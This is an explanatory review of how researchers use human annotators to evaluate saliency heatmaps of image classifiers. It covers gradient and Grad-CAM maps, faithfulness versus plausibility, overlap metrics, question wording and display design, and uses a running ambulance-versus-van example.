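# Human annotation interfaces for evaluating saliency explanations of image classifiers

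## What a heatmap shows and what a human label adds

A saliency map, or heatmap, scores how much each pixel in an image mattered to a classifier's output. It shows where in the image the evidence lay, but not what that evidence depicts. Annotation interfaces collect that missing information from people. These annotators name the highlighted parts, say whether the highlight looks relevant, or try to use it in a task. Some are experts, and many are crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay through an online platform. Researchers usually collect these labels because they suspect a classifier has learned something it shouldn't have, such as recognising a vehicle by the sky behind it.

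An image classifier takes an image $x$ and computes one number for every class it knows. This number is the class score, $S_c(x)$ for class $c$. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score:

$$\text{class}(x) = \arg\max_{c \in C} S_c(x)$$

where $C$ is the set of all classes. Most networks also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one, but heatmap methods often start from the raw scores. The probability of "ambulance" can rise merely because the score for "van" fell, whereas the raw ambulance score concerns ambulances alone.

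The running example is a classifier that separates ambulances from vans. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) used this task in work on labelling heatmaps. The photograph shows the side of a white ambulance under a blue sky, with a blue cross painted over an orange stripe. The classifier predicts "ambulance", and the heatmap has a single bright patch over the cross.

### Computing the map from gradients

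The simplest heatmap comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who begin with a classifier so simple that it needs no explaining. Suppose the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, where $x$ is the image written out as one long list of numbers, $w_c$ holds one weight per number and $b_c$ is a constant. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, matters a lot. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but very close to one particular photograph $x_0$ it behaves roughly like one, and the weights of that local approximation are the derivatives of the score:

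$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x = x_0}$$

A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Since a colour photograph has three values per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute size:

$$M_c(i,j) = \max_{k} \left| w_{(i,j,k)} \right|$$

Here $M_c(i,j)$ is the heatmap's value at row $i$ and column $j$, and $k$ runs over red, green and blue. If the value at some pixel of the cross is 0.02, changing one of that pixel's colour values by one unit changes the ambulance score by about 0.02.

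The gradient measures how the score responds to tiny changes in the image, so it does not show what would happen if the whole cross vanished. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that an important feature can saturate the score, so that its overall effect is large but its derivative at that point is small. A cross that decides the classification could therefore appear dark in the heatmap.

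Gradient maps are also speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that much of the speckle is meaningless, because the derivatives swing sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_m), \qquad \epsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

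The number of copies is $n$, and $\epsilon_m$ is the noise in copy $m$, which the method draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues found that a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little difference. They judged this by eye because they had no ground truth, so these settings give maps that look coherent but may not be correct.

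### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works further inside the network. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late layer, works out how much each one matters to the class, and adds them up in that proportion:

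$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $A^k_{ij}$ is its value at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient of the class score over feature map $k$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the heatmap $L^c$ shows only evidence in favour of the class.

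A toy network has two feature maps. The first responds to crosses. It has the value 3 in the cell over the ambulance's cross and 0 elsewhere, and its weight is 0.5. The second responds to plain metal panels. It has the value 2 in that cell and in the cell next to it, and its weight is −0.2 because plain panels count towards "van". The cell over the cross gets 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.1. Its neighbour gets −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0, so the heatmap shows a bright cell beside a dark one.

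Real grids are coarse too. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, which makes it smooth without adding detail. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) state in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that no map can resolve anything finer than one cell of its layer. If the cross and a length of orange stripe fall into the same cell, Grad-CAM cannot separate them, and an annotator who sees a soft blob over both has to guess between them.

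Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, cut the image into patches and process each as a token. They have no feature maps in Grad-CAM's sense, so anyone applying Grad-CAM to them must choose a substitute. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that did so and found that most did not fully describe their choice. Without that description, readers of an annotation study can't tell which heatmaps the annotators saw.

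### One bright patch, four readings

Even if the heatmap of the ambulance is perfectly accurate, and the bright patch marks the pixels that drove the score, that patch covers a cross, the colour blue, part of a stripe and the side of a vehicle. The heatmap is consistent with the classifier relying on any of these, but each would lead to different mistakes. A classifier that responds to the cross will call a van with a cross on it an ambulance. One that responds to blue will mislabel a plumber's van with a blue logo. Reliance on stripes would cause errors on striped delivery vans, and reliance on the vehicle's side would cause errors on almost any van in profile.

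Heatmaps are especially hard to interpret when classes share a body plan. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird species. The heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so they look nearly identical, and a viewer can only guess whether colour, texture or shape led to the decision.

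A person's label picks one reading and writes it down. The vocabulary for this is small:

- A **part** is a nameable piece of an object or scene, such as a cross, a wheel or the sky. Balayn and colleagues use the term "entity type".
- An **attribute** is a property of a part, such as its colour, length or texture.
- A **concept** is a part, an attribute or a combination of them, used as a unit of explanation. "Cross", "blue" and "blue cross" are three concepts.

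An annotator's reading of a heatmap may be wrong. People tend to name objects, so most annotators would probably write "cross" here even if the classifier relied only on the color blue. Labeling more images helps correct this. If blue is what counts, the bright patches on other ambulances will fall on blue doors and blue lettering, and "blue" will appear in the labels more consistently than "cross". SECA, a framework by Balayn and colleagues for turning labels into statistics, therefore records the part, the attribute and the pair separately so that an analyst can test each on its own.

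Balayn and colleagues (2021) argued that this labelling still needed people, because the segmentation software they tried treated an ambulance as a single block and labelled it a bus. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming. It lists likely attributes for each class, finds them in the images with a text-prompted segmentation model, and produces heatmaps for concepts such as "yellow beak". However, it keeps concepts partly according to how well they cover the object. This suits describing an ambulance, but it makes it harder to catch a classifier that relies on the sky. An annotator who starts from the highlighted region, without a list, can write "sky" as easily as "cross".

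### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

So far we have assumed that the heatmap is accurate, but real ones may not be. They can be judged on three separate qualities. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used, plausibility is how convincing people find it, and usefulness is whether it helps someone do a task. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language processing whose distinctions also apply to images.

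Faithfulness and plausibility are measured differently. In a common automated test of faithfulness, a program deletes the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and records how fast the class score falls. To measure plausibility, researchers ask people for their opinions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated heatmaps from 1 to 5 on whether they gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they inspired trust in it.

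For usefulness, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had people learn to predict the classifier's answers, and defined

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for a new image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ images with their heatmaps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the same images without heatmaps. If people predict correctly 60% of the time without heatmaps and 75% with them, the score is 1.25. The true label plays no part, because the person is learning about the classifier and not about ambulances.

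Suppose the ambulance classifier relies on blue sky because the ambulances in its training photographs stood outdoors and the vans stood in garages. A heatmap that highlights the cross is then highly plausible but unfaithful. Anyone who learns from it will wrongly expect the classifier to label an ambulance in a garage "ambulance" rather than "van". A heatmap that highlights the sky is faithful and exposes the fault, but raters who expect to see a vehicle highlighted may well give it a low score. If the same sky evidence appears as faint speckle over half the picture, the heatmap can still pass the deletion test, but viewers will learn nothing from it.

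An unfaithful map can even be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights sensible words when the model is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. In the ambulance example, such a system would highlight the cross when the classifier is right and a random bit of road when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to distrust the classifier and would do better at their task, even though the map never showed them the sky. Colin and colleagues prevent users from relying on this cue by removing the heatmaps before the test.

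These gaps turn up in practice. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, whose maps hugged the signer's fingers neatly while the Grad-CAM maps spilled over the whole hand. The neat maps were the less faithful. When the network received only the region they marked, its confidence dropped by 97.40% on average, because it had been using the rest of the hand. (The exact figure deserves some caution: Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues refuse to report this "average drop" measure, citing a known flaw in it.)

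In a starker case, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that, among the existing methods they tested on brain scans, LayerCAM placed its brightest point inside the tumour most often. They then replaced the weights of the network's final classifying stage with random numbers, so that it could no longer classify anything, and LayerCAM's maps barely changed (their rank correlation with the originals was 0.920). A map that barely changes when the classifier stops working is mostly a picture of the scan. However, the comparison used the network's deepest layer, and LayerCAM's designers also meant it for shallower ones.

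A faithful explanation may still not be useful. In experiments with 1,150 participants, Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness measures they examined predicted whether a saliency method would help people.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who already knew what the model used would not need the explanation. Asking annotators whether a highlight is "correct" therefore measures plausibility, however carefully the question is worded. Asking them what the highlight covers avoids this problem, but the label is then only as faithful as the heatmap. To check the heatmap and the label together, researchers need a classifier whose real cue they already know, which they can get by planting a cue in the training data.

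### Measuring overlap

Many studies compare a highlighted region with a region that a person drew. The standard measure is intersection over union, or IoU, the overlap of the two regions divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$A$ and $B$ are sets of pixels, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a set. A heatmap has shades, so someone must choose a cut-off to turn it into a set. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, for example, keep every pixel with at least half the map's maximum value. Suppose this leaves a 40 × 30 patch (1,200 pixels) on the ambulance, an annotator has drawn a 30 × 30 box (900 pixels) around the cross, and the two share 600 pixels. Together they cover 1,200 + 900 − 600 = 1,500 pixels, so the IoU is 600 / 1,500 = 0.4. IoU ranges from 0 for regions with no overlap to 1 for identical regions.

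IoU depends heavily on what the annotator outlined. If the box goes around the whole ambulance and fills 44% of the photograph, a map that highlights only a patch of the vehicle covering 4% of the photograph scores 4 / 44, or about 0.09. A useless map that highlights every pixel scores 0.44. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on ordinary photographs in which objects filled 44% of the frame on average. Their own method put a median of 78.3% of its heat inside the annotated boxes, against 64.5% for Grad-CAM++, but its IoU was lower, at 26.1% against 42.8%. Because a person drew the box, a high IoU shows that the map agrees with that person. If the classifier relies on the sky, a faithful map will score close to zero.

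### Two jobs for an annotation interface

The first use of these interfaces is to help developers interpret large numbers of heatmaps. A developer can form an impression from ten heatmaps, but with a thousand, someone has to decide what each patch depicts, remember it, and relate it to the classifier's answers. Automatically grouping similar patches does not remove this work. When Balayn and colleagues tried this on pictures of fish, the method could return a group containing grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark stomach, leaving it unclear whether the group represented "grey" or "shark". Human labels turn each image into a row of words that can be counted.

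Researchers also use these interfaces to compare saliency methods. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowd workers heatmaps of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. Workers chose correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version of Grad-CAM, and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient map. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used a similar design with 200 participants, who did not know what each heatmap was meant to show.

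Studies can go wrong when they use one set of labels to evaluate both the classifier and the saliency method. If annotators keep writing "sky", the classifier may be relying on the sky, or the saliency method may be highlighting it even though the classifier doesn't use it, and the labels look the same in both cases. A study of the classifier therefore has to assume the saliency method is accurate or test it separately. A study of saliency methods needs a classifier whose behaviour is already known, or a task in which a misleading map leads people to answer incorrectly.

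## Choosing the question and displaying the heatmap

Before anyone labels a heatmap, the researcher has to decide what to ask about it and how to draw it. Most studies use one of five kinds of question:

| Question | Wording for the ambulance | What the answers measure | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the highlight | What does the bright area show? | What people see there | Which of the things they name the classifier used |
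| Judge its relevance | Is the bright area mainly on the vehicle? | Whether the highlight falls where the researcher expects | Which part of the vehicle it covers, or what it covers instead |
| Mark a region | Which area tells you that this is an ambulance? | The evidence a person would use | The evidence the classifier used |
| Rate the explanation | How good is this explanation, from 1 to 5? | How convincing people find it | Whether it is true |
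| Do a task | Will the classifier call this new photograph an ambulance? | Whether heatmaps help people predict the classifier | Whether the highlighted pixels are what helped |

Descriptions give the most information, but people use different words for the same thing, so someone has to sort the answers afterwards. The question should ask only about what annotators can see in the picture. "What made the classifier choose ambulance?" leads them to guess at a mechanism they can't see, and they will answer from what they know about ambulances. Prediction tasks are harder to set up, but a researcher can mark the answers right or wrong by checking them against the classifier's output.

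### Yes-no questions

Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, asked 5,893 crowd workers yes-no questions. CRAYON, a system that retrains classifiers to rely less on irrelevant parts of an image, used their answers. The study used three photograph datasets in which irrelevant features can help a classifier guess the label. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training photographs show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land, so a classifier can usually guess the type of bird from the background. In Biased CelebA, a set of faces, almost everyone with black hair is smiling and almost everyone with blond hair is not. The Backgrounds Challenge has nine broad classes, such as dogs and wheeled vehicles, and classifiers trained on it often rely on the object's surroundings.

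For the bird images, Lee and colleagues asked workers, "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" For the Backgrounds Challenge, they asked the same question about the labelled object. They included "mainly" so that workers would answer yes only if they strongly agreed, not just because some of the highlight touched the bird. For the faces, they asked, "Can you determine if the person in the image is smiling?"

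The question about faces is more lenient. A highlight that covers both the mouth and the blond hair still lets a worker see the smile, so the worker answers yes, even though hair colour is the shortcut the researchers wanted to remove. The word "mainly" gives workers some reason to reject such a highlight.

In a pilot study, Lee and colleagues first tried the conventional red overlay alone, but it could hide the image's content, which made relevance hard to judge. They also tried varying the opacity, so that areas with more Grad-CAM attention appeared more solid, but this was hard to read where the important area was white. For the birds and the Backgrounds Challenge, they therefore showed the original photograph, the version with varying opacity and the version with red highlighting together. For the faces, they used only the version with varying opacity, because skin colours filled most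 of each picture and many participants had found that version sufficient.

Two workers judged each image. CRAYON treated the heatmap as relevant if both answered yes and as irrelevant if both answered no. It did not use split answers to guide the classifier, since the disagreement might mean that the heatmap was ambiguous. This is a sensible rule for choosing training data, but a study that measures how often a classifier relies on the background should report the split cases too, because leaving them out removes the hardest images from the count. Agreement between two workers also does little to rule out careless answers, since two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time.

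CRAYON then retrains the classifier with an extra penalty on its heatmaps. Let $M$ be the heatmap that the workers judged and $M'$ the heatmap of the classifier during retraining, both scaled so that their largest value is 1. The penalty for an image depends on the workers' answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{yes}} = \sum_{i,j} M'(i,j)\,\bigl(1 - M(i,j)\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{no}} = \sum_{i,j} M'(i,j)\,M(i,j)$$

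The classifier is penalized for highlighting areas that the old heatmap left dark if the workers answer yes, and for highlighting the same areas as before if they answer no. Suppose a heatmap has two cells, with 1 on the sky and 0.2 on the ambulance, and both workers answer no. If the heatmap stays the same, the penalty is 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04. If it changes to 0.1 on the sky and 1 on the ambulance, the penalty falls to 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.3. The ordinary penalty for wrong classifications still applies, so the classifier can't ignore accuracy to lower the heatmap penalty.

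Lee and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, and reported the worst group. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 28.35% to 72.31% in Waterbirds and from 32.60% to 83.29% among the faces. In the Backgrounds Challenge, accuracy on photographs with shuffled backgrounds rose less, from 78.27% to 80.85%. Answers for about 500 of the 4,795 bird photographs were enough to bring the worst group to roughly 70%. The "yes" answers helped more than the "no" answers, since a "no" rules out one region without identifying a better one. Accuracy for the worst bird group reached 67.38% with only the "yes" penalty and 46.57% with only the "no" penalty.

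On Waterbirds, CRAYON did better than even the methods that received boxes or full outlines of the birds, the best of which reached 66.36%. On the Backgrounds Challenge, it beat the method using boxes by only 80.85% to 80.82%. A version of the system also asked workers about individual neurons. Workers saw the image patches that activated a neuron most strongly and said whether each patch was on the bird, and CRAYON removed the neurons for which most answers were no. Combining both kinds of answer raised accuracy on the worst bird group to 76.04%.

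These gains suggest that yes-no answers are a good training signal, but they don't show how many individual answers were correct. The answers also wouldn't help someone who didn't already know what the classifier should use. If workers say that a highlight is not on the ambulance, the researcher still has to find out whether it is on the sky, the road or a passer-by.

### Two questions instead of one

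A highlight can leave out something necessary or include something irrelevant. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, asked about these faults separately. Their classifier labelled photographs of people as men or women. Annotators said whether the highlighted area contained the details they needed to make that decision, and then whether it contained unnecessary ones. A highlight counted as "reasonable" only if the annotator answered yes to the first question and no to the second.

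Gao and colleagues then compared these judgements with the classifier's accuracy. Their baseline classifier was right on 616 of 750 test photographs, but for 310 of those, about half, most annotators found the highlight unreasonable, which could not be seen from accuracy alone. Three people watched a 15-minute training video, took a short quiz, and then judged all the photographs. They agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.75 and 0.8 for each pair.

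Close agreement within a group doesn't guarantee that another group would give the same answers. A single annotator had earlier applied the same two questions to 750 other photographs from the same collection and found 31% of the highlights unreasonable. The three test annotators found 55% unreasonable for nearly the same classifier. The different photographs or a lenient single annotator may explain the gap, but the test annotators also saw each baseline heatmap alongside heatmaps from three retrained classifiers, and a mediocre heatmap may look worse next to better ones.

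### Drawing regions and judging explanations

In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built one interface for drawing and another for judging. In the drawing interface, annotators mark the areas of a photograph that they associate with the classification, and the software turns their strokes into a mask. Five annotators produced more than 6,500 masks this way for two sets of photographs, one of men and women and the other of natural and urban scenes.

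The judging interface shows five explanations of the same image in random order, with three questions about the quality of each. Zhang and colleagues built it for model-generated explanations, but they also had several evaluators use it to review the regions that annotators had drawn. This check is useful because every heatmap would otherwise be scored against one person's drawing.

Once people have drawn a region, software can score any number of heatmaps against it without further annotation. Zhang and colleagues used IoU and the pointing game, which is the share of images in which the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the drawn region. The two scores can differ widely. On X-rays of luggage, where inspectors had boxed the prohibited items, Grad-CAM's average IoU with one network was only 0.12, but its brightest point fell inside the box 70% of the time. A blurry highlight centred on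 a small knife would produce this pattern. The pointing game is suitable for testing whether a heatmap locates the knife, and IoU for testing whether it outlines it.

Neither score measures faithfulness. On the photographs of men and women, two methods matched the drawn regions about equally well but differed widely on one test of faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients while a blank image gradually turns into the photograph, with RISE, which hides random parts of the photograph and records how the class score changes. With one of the networks, Integrated Gradients had an IoU of 0.344 with the drawn regions and RISE had 0.342. The researchers then restored pixels to a blank image, starting with those that each heatmap ranked highest, and averaged the probability of the class as pixels were added. RISE scored 0.845 and Integrated Gradients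 0.363. Some of that gap may come from the test itself, since scattered pixels on a blank background look nothing like a photograph.

For their sets of pets and everyday objects, Zhang and colleagues skipped the drawing and used the outline of the whole object. This takes less work, but it has the same drawback as the box around the whole ambulance, because a heatmap that highlighted only a dog's head would get a low IoU.

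### Rating scales and forced choices

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) argue in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* that people don't agree on what the steps of a rating scale mean. When annotators rate something vague, such as how similar two image regions are, one person's 4 may be another's 2. Rating scales can therefore be less informative than they seem, even though they have more steps than yes-no questions. They were criticizing HIVE, an earlier framework for having people evaluate visual explanations. They studied part-prototype classifiers, which match patches of a new photograph to stored patches from the training images, but the objection applies equally to heatmaps.

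Davoodi and colleagues replaced the scale with a choice between two explanations. Workers saw a highlighted patch from each of two classifiers and picked the better one, meaning the one that contained identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. To qualify, workers had to answer all seven practice pairs correctly, and two of every ten pairs in the main study were checks with known answers.

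A forced choice has its own weakness, because one option wins even if both are bad. Davoodi and colleagues therefore ran further experiments in which workers could also answer "Both" or "None". This changed the results most when workers judged whether a stored patch and the matching patch in a new photograph showed the same thing. In the forced choice, a classifier called TesNet won 71.88% of its comparisons. TesNet was the best of seven methods, but workers accepted only 42.98% of its matches once they could reject both options.

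The objection to scales is strongest when someone wants to interpret a score on its own. Gao and colleagues used a five-point scale to compare four versions of their classifier, and the average rating rose from 2.82 for the baseline to 3.97 for the best version. All seven raters judged every version, so a generous rater raised all four averages alike. The ranking also matched those from the yes-no questions and from IoU. This makes the ranking believable, but it is much less clear whether 3.97 means that the explanations were good.

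People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have read a heatmap correctly. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 crowd workers used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right.

Forced choices, like ratings, still measure plausibility and not faithfulness.

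### Telling annotators what the map explains

Annotators can also misread a heatmap if they aren't told what it is meant to explain. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" have different correct heatmaps. Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. The paper calls an explanation pointwise if it explains one answer by itself, and contrastive if it explains one answer over another. Either kind can concern a single class, such as sports cars, or a group, such as cars.

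The heatmaps differ because the calculations do. Ordinary Grad-CAM starts from the score of one class. In Elisha and colleagues' contrastive version, the starting point is the difference between two scores:

$$S_{A,B}(x) = S_A(x) - S_B(x)$$

Here $A$ is the class to explain and $B$ is the alternative. The rest of the calculation stays the same, except that it keeps negative values, which mark evidence for $B$.

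The toy network from the ambulance example shows the effect. It had a feature map for crosses, with a weight of 0.5 towards "ambulance", and one for plain metal panels, with a weight of −0.2. Suppose it also has a feature map for wheels, with a weight of 0.4 and a value of 3 in one cell. In the ordinary heatmap, the wheel gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, slightly more than the 1.1 in the cell with the cross. Now suppose the weights towards "van" are 0 for crosses, 0.3 for panels and 0.4 for wheels. In the contrastive heatmap, the wheel gets 3 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0 and disappears. The cell with the cross gets 3 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.2 − 0.3) = 0.5, and the plain panel beside it gets −1, which counts as evidence for "van".

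Both heatmaps are correct, but an annotator who thinks the ordinary one explains "why ambulance and not van?" will report that the classifier mistakes wheels for a sign of an ambulance. The instructions should state the comparison, for example, "The bright areas are the ones that made the classifier favour ambulance over van." If the heatmap makes no comparison, they should say that bright areas may also count towards other classes.

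To compare a class with a whole group, Elisha and colleagues subtract the sum of the scores of all the other classes in the group. If these are raw scores and the group has nine other kinds of car, this subtracts the wheels' score nine times and makes the wheels strongly negative, even though they don't distinguish the classes. Subtracting the average instead would make the heatmap easier for annotators to read.

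Elisha and colleagues tested their heatmaps by deleting pixels and measuring the classifier's response, not by showing them to people. We do not know how often annotators confuse the two kinds of heatmap, but a sentence in the instructions distinguishing them would take little effort to add.

### Overlay, mask or outline

The usual display is a semi-transparent layer of colour, running from red for the most important pixels through green to blue for the least important. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) argues against this display because its colours interfere with those of the photograph, and because the unimportant regions stay visible and can draw the eye. Its alternative is to blur the unimportant regions and leave the important ones sharp.

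Interference matters most when annotators have to name colours. A red layer over the ambulance's blue cross may turn it purple, and annotators will then label it "purple cross". Blurring avoids this, but it can hide the surroundings needed to recognise a small part. Showing the untouched photograph next to the heatmap, as Lee and colleagues did, helps with both problems.

Another option is to outline the important area. Davoodi and colleagues found that heatmaps often covered much of the image, and that the rectangles used by some classifiers could mislead. In one case the heatmap highlighted only background, but the rectangle around it included part of the subject, so the classifier appeared to be using the right evidence. The researchers instead outlined the area with activation above 70%. This outline follows the shape of the highlight and leaves the photograph visible.

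Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, compared three displays: a mask that showed only the pixels above a cut-off, a set of five contour lines, and a continuous heatmap. They assigned 30 people to each display. Each participant saw 60 photographs with an object outlined, and for each photograph a grid of nine versions of the same Grad-CAM map with different cut-offs or colour ranges. Participants selected every version that they thought captured the object well. The researchers chose imperfect maps because it is already clear how people judge an obvious hit or miss.

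People responded more strongly to better alignment when they could see different levels of importance. For every 0.1 increase in IoU, participants accepted about 0.85 more of the nine versions with contours and 0.80 more with heatmaps, but only 0.44 more with masks. In one example, a map of a polar bear highlighted the upper and lower body with a dimmer area between them. One participant accepted six of the nine heatmap versions, apparently treating the dim area as part of the bear. Another participant accepted three of the mask versions, in which the bear was split in two.

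Participants also accepted more versions of maps that spilled beyond the object (3.6) than of maps that missed part of it (2.4). They tolerated spill most in contours (4.2) and heatmaps (3.9) and least in masks (2.6). This tolerance is a problem for someone looking for hidden biases, because the spill may be the evidence they need. If an ambulance heatmap covers the vehicle and much of the sky, viewers of a continuous heatmap may dismiss the sky as a faint fringe. A mask makes the sky harder to ignore, but it also makes weak evidence look as important as strong evidence.

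### Choosing a cut-off

Masks and outlines need a cut-off, which can change the annotator's label even when the classifier and saliency method stay the same. Suppose a heatmap has a value of 1.0 on the ambulance's cross, 0.6 on the stripe and 0.4 on the sky. With a cut-off of 0.7, the annotator sees only the cross. A cut-off of 0.5 adds the stripe, and 0.3 adds the sky.

Zhao and colleagues found that no single cut-off suited every map. People preferred higher cut-offs for maps that extended beyond the object, because these trimmed the excess, and lower ones for maps that covered too little of it. A researcher who adjusts each image until it looks right will therefore make the heatmaps seem more plausible than they are. It is safer to fix the cut-off before collecting labels and repeat part of the study at another value.

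A continuous heatmap doesn't remove the decision. In CRAYON's question about "the strong highlight", each worker had to decide what counted as strong.

Scaling can also mislead people. Software commonly rescales every heatmap so that its largest value becomes 1, as Gao and colleagues did. Every photograph then gets a bright patch, even if the classifier found little evidence in it, and two maps with peaks of 0.1 and 10 can look identical. If the strength of the evidence matters to the study, the researcher should use one scale for all the images or print the classifier's score beside each.

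Annotators also judge a heatmap against the ones they have already seen. In early trials, Zhao and colleagues showed one display at a time, and the answers varied widely and depended heavily on the order, so they switched to grids. A large labelling study can't always show nine versions of every item, but it can randomise the order and begin with practice examples that range from good to bad.

### Static or interactive displays

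An interactive display lets annotators adjust the heatmap themselves. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tested this with 24 people who had varying knowledge of birds and machine learning. Each participant tried 12 mock-up explanations of a bird classifier, for about two minutes each, and identified the most and least important parts of the bird. The mock-ups covered heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation, each in a static version and three interactive ones:

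- **Filtering** added a slider that hid or revealed information by importance. For heatmaps, it controlled a mask that grew or shrank. The researchers dropped the colour scale here because a mask on top of it would have made the bird hard to see.
- **Overlays** named the nearest part of the bird when the participant moved the pointer over the heatmap.
- **Counterfactuals** let participants change the bird, for instance by turning a red wing blue, and see how the explanation and the prediction changed.

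Participants preferred overlays to both the static version and counterfactuals, and found them easiest for connecting pixels with named parts. Half of the participants said that filtering made the explanations less overwhelming. Twenty found counterfactuals useful for understanding the classifier's reasoning in general, but 12 found them overwhelming. Six menus with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and participants struggled to tell which change had caused which effect. In 61 of 72 trials, they worked around this by making one edit at a time and undoing it before trying another.

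Because of these difficulties, the researchers recommend that designers prevent edits from interacting, for example by allowing only one at a time, and limit the number of possible inputs and outputs so that people can explore them all. They also recommend making the initial static view good enough for someone who never uses the controls.

The study is better evidence about what people like than about what helps them. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions. Because the explanations were mock-ups, the study also could not show whether interaction helps people catch a real classifier's mistakes. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users might keep editing an image until the explanation fits what they already believe.

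The most popular feature, displaying the name of the part under the pointer, is unsuitable for collecting labels. If the interface displays "beak", annotators will write "beak", and the researcher will have collected the software's labels instead of theirs. Sliders are less of a problem, but people will stop them at different points and so describe different regions of the same heatmap. An interface with a slider should start everyone at the same cut-off and record where each annotator left it.

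## Asking annotators to describe highlighted parts in their own words

SECA's form gives annotators no list of parts to copy from, so they describe whatever the heatmap highlights in their own words. Soilis (2020) developed an early version of SECA in the master's thesis *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, which explains the form's design in detail. Balayn and colleagues later gave the task to crowd workers.

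### What the annotator does

The annotator begins with a short introduction about how the labels will help, because people tend to work more carefully when they know this. The introduction leaves out what the classifier is for, because someone who knew that it sorted people by gender might look only at hair and faces. The annotator then reads two worked examples. Soilis recognised that these might steer annotators towards particular readings, but thought the task would be too confusing without them.

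The photographs then appear in random order, each next to a copy with the heatmap laid over it at 50% opacity. For every highlighted area, the annotator:

1. decides what the area shows;
2. draws a box around it;
3. types one word for the part in a field called "Element";
4. types its attributes in a second field, separated by commas.

For the bright patch on the ambulance, this gives a box around the cross, with "cross" in the first field and "blue" in the second. If the heatmap also highlights the stripe, the stripe gets its own box, with "stripe" and "orange". With separate fields, the researcher doesn't have to work out later which word names the part. The fields also prompt annotators to mention properties, such as length or texture, that they might otherwise leave out.

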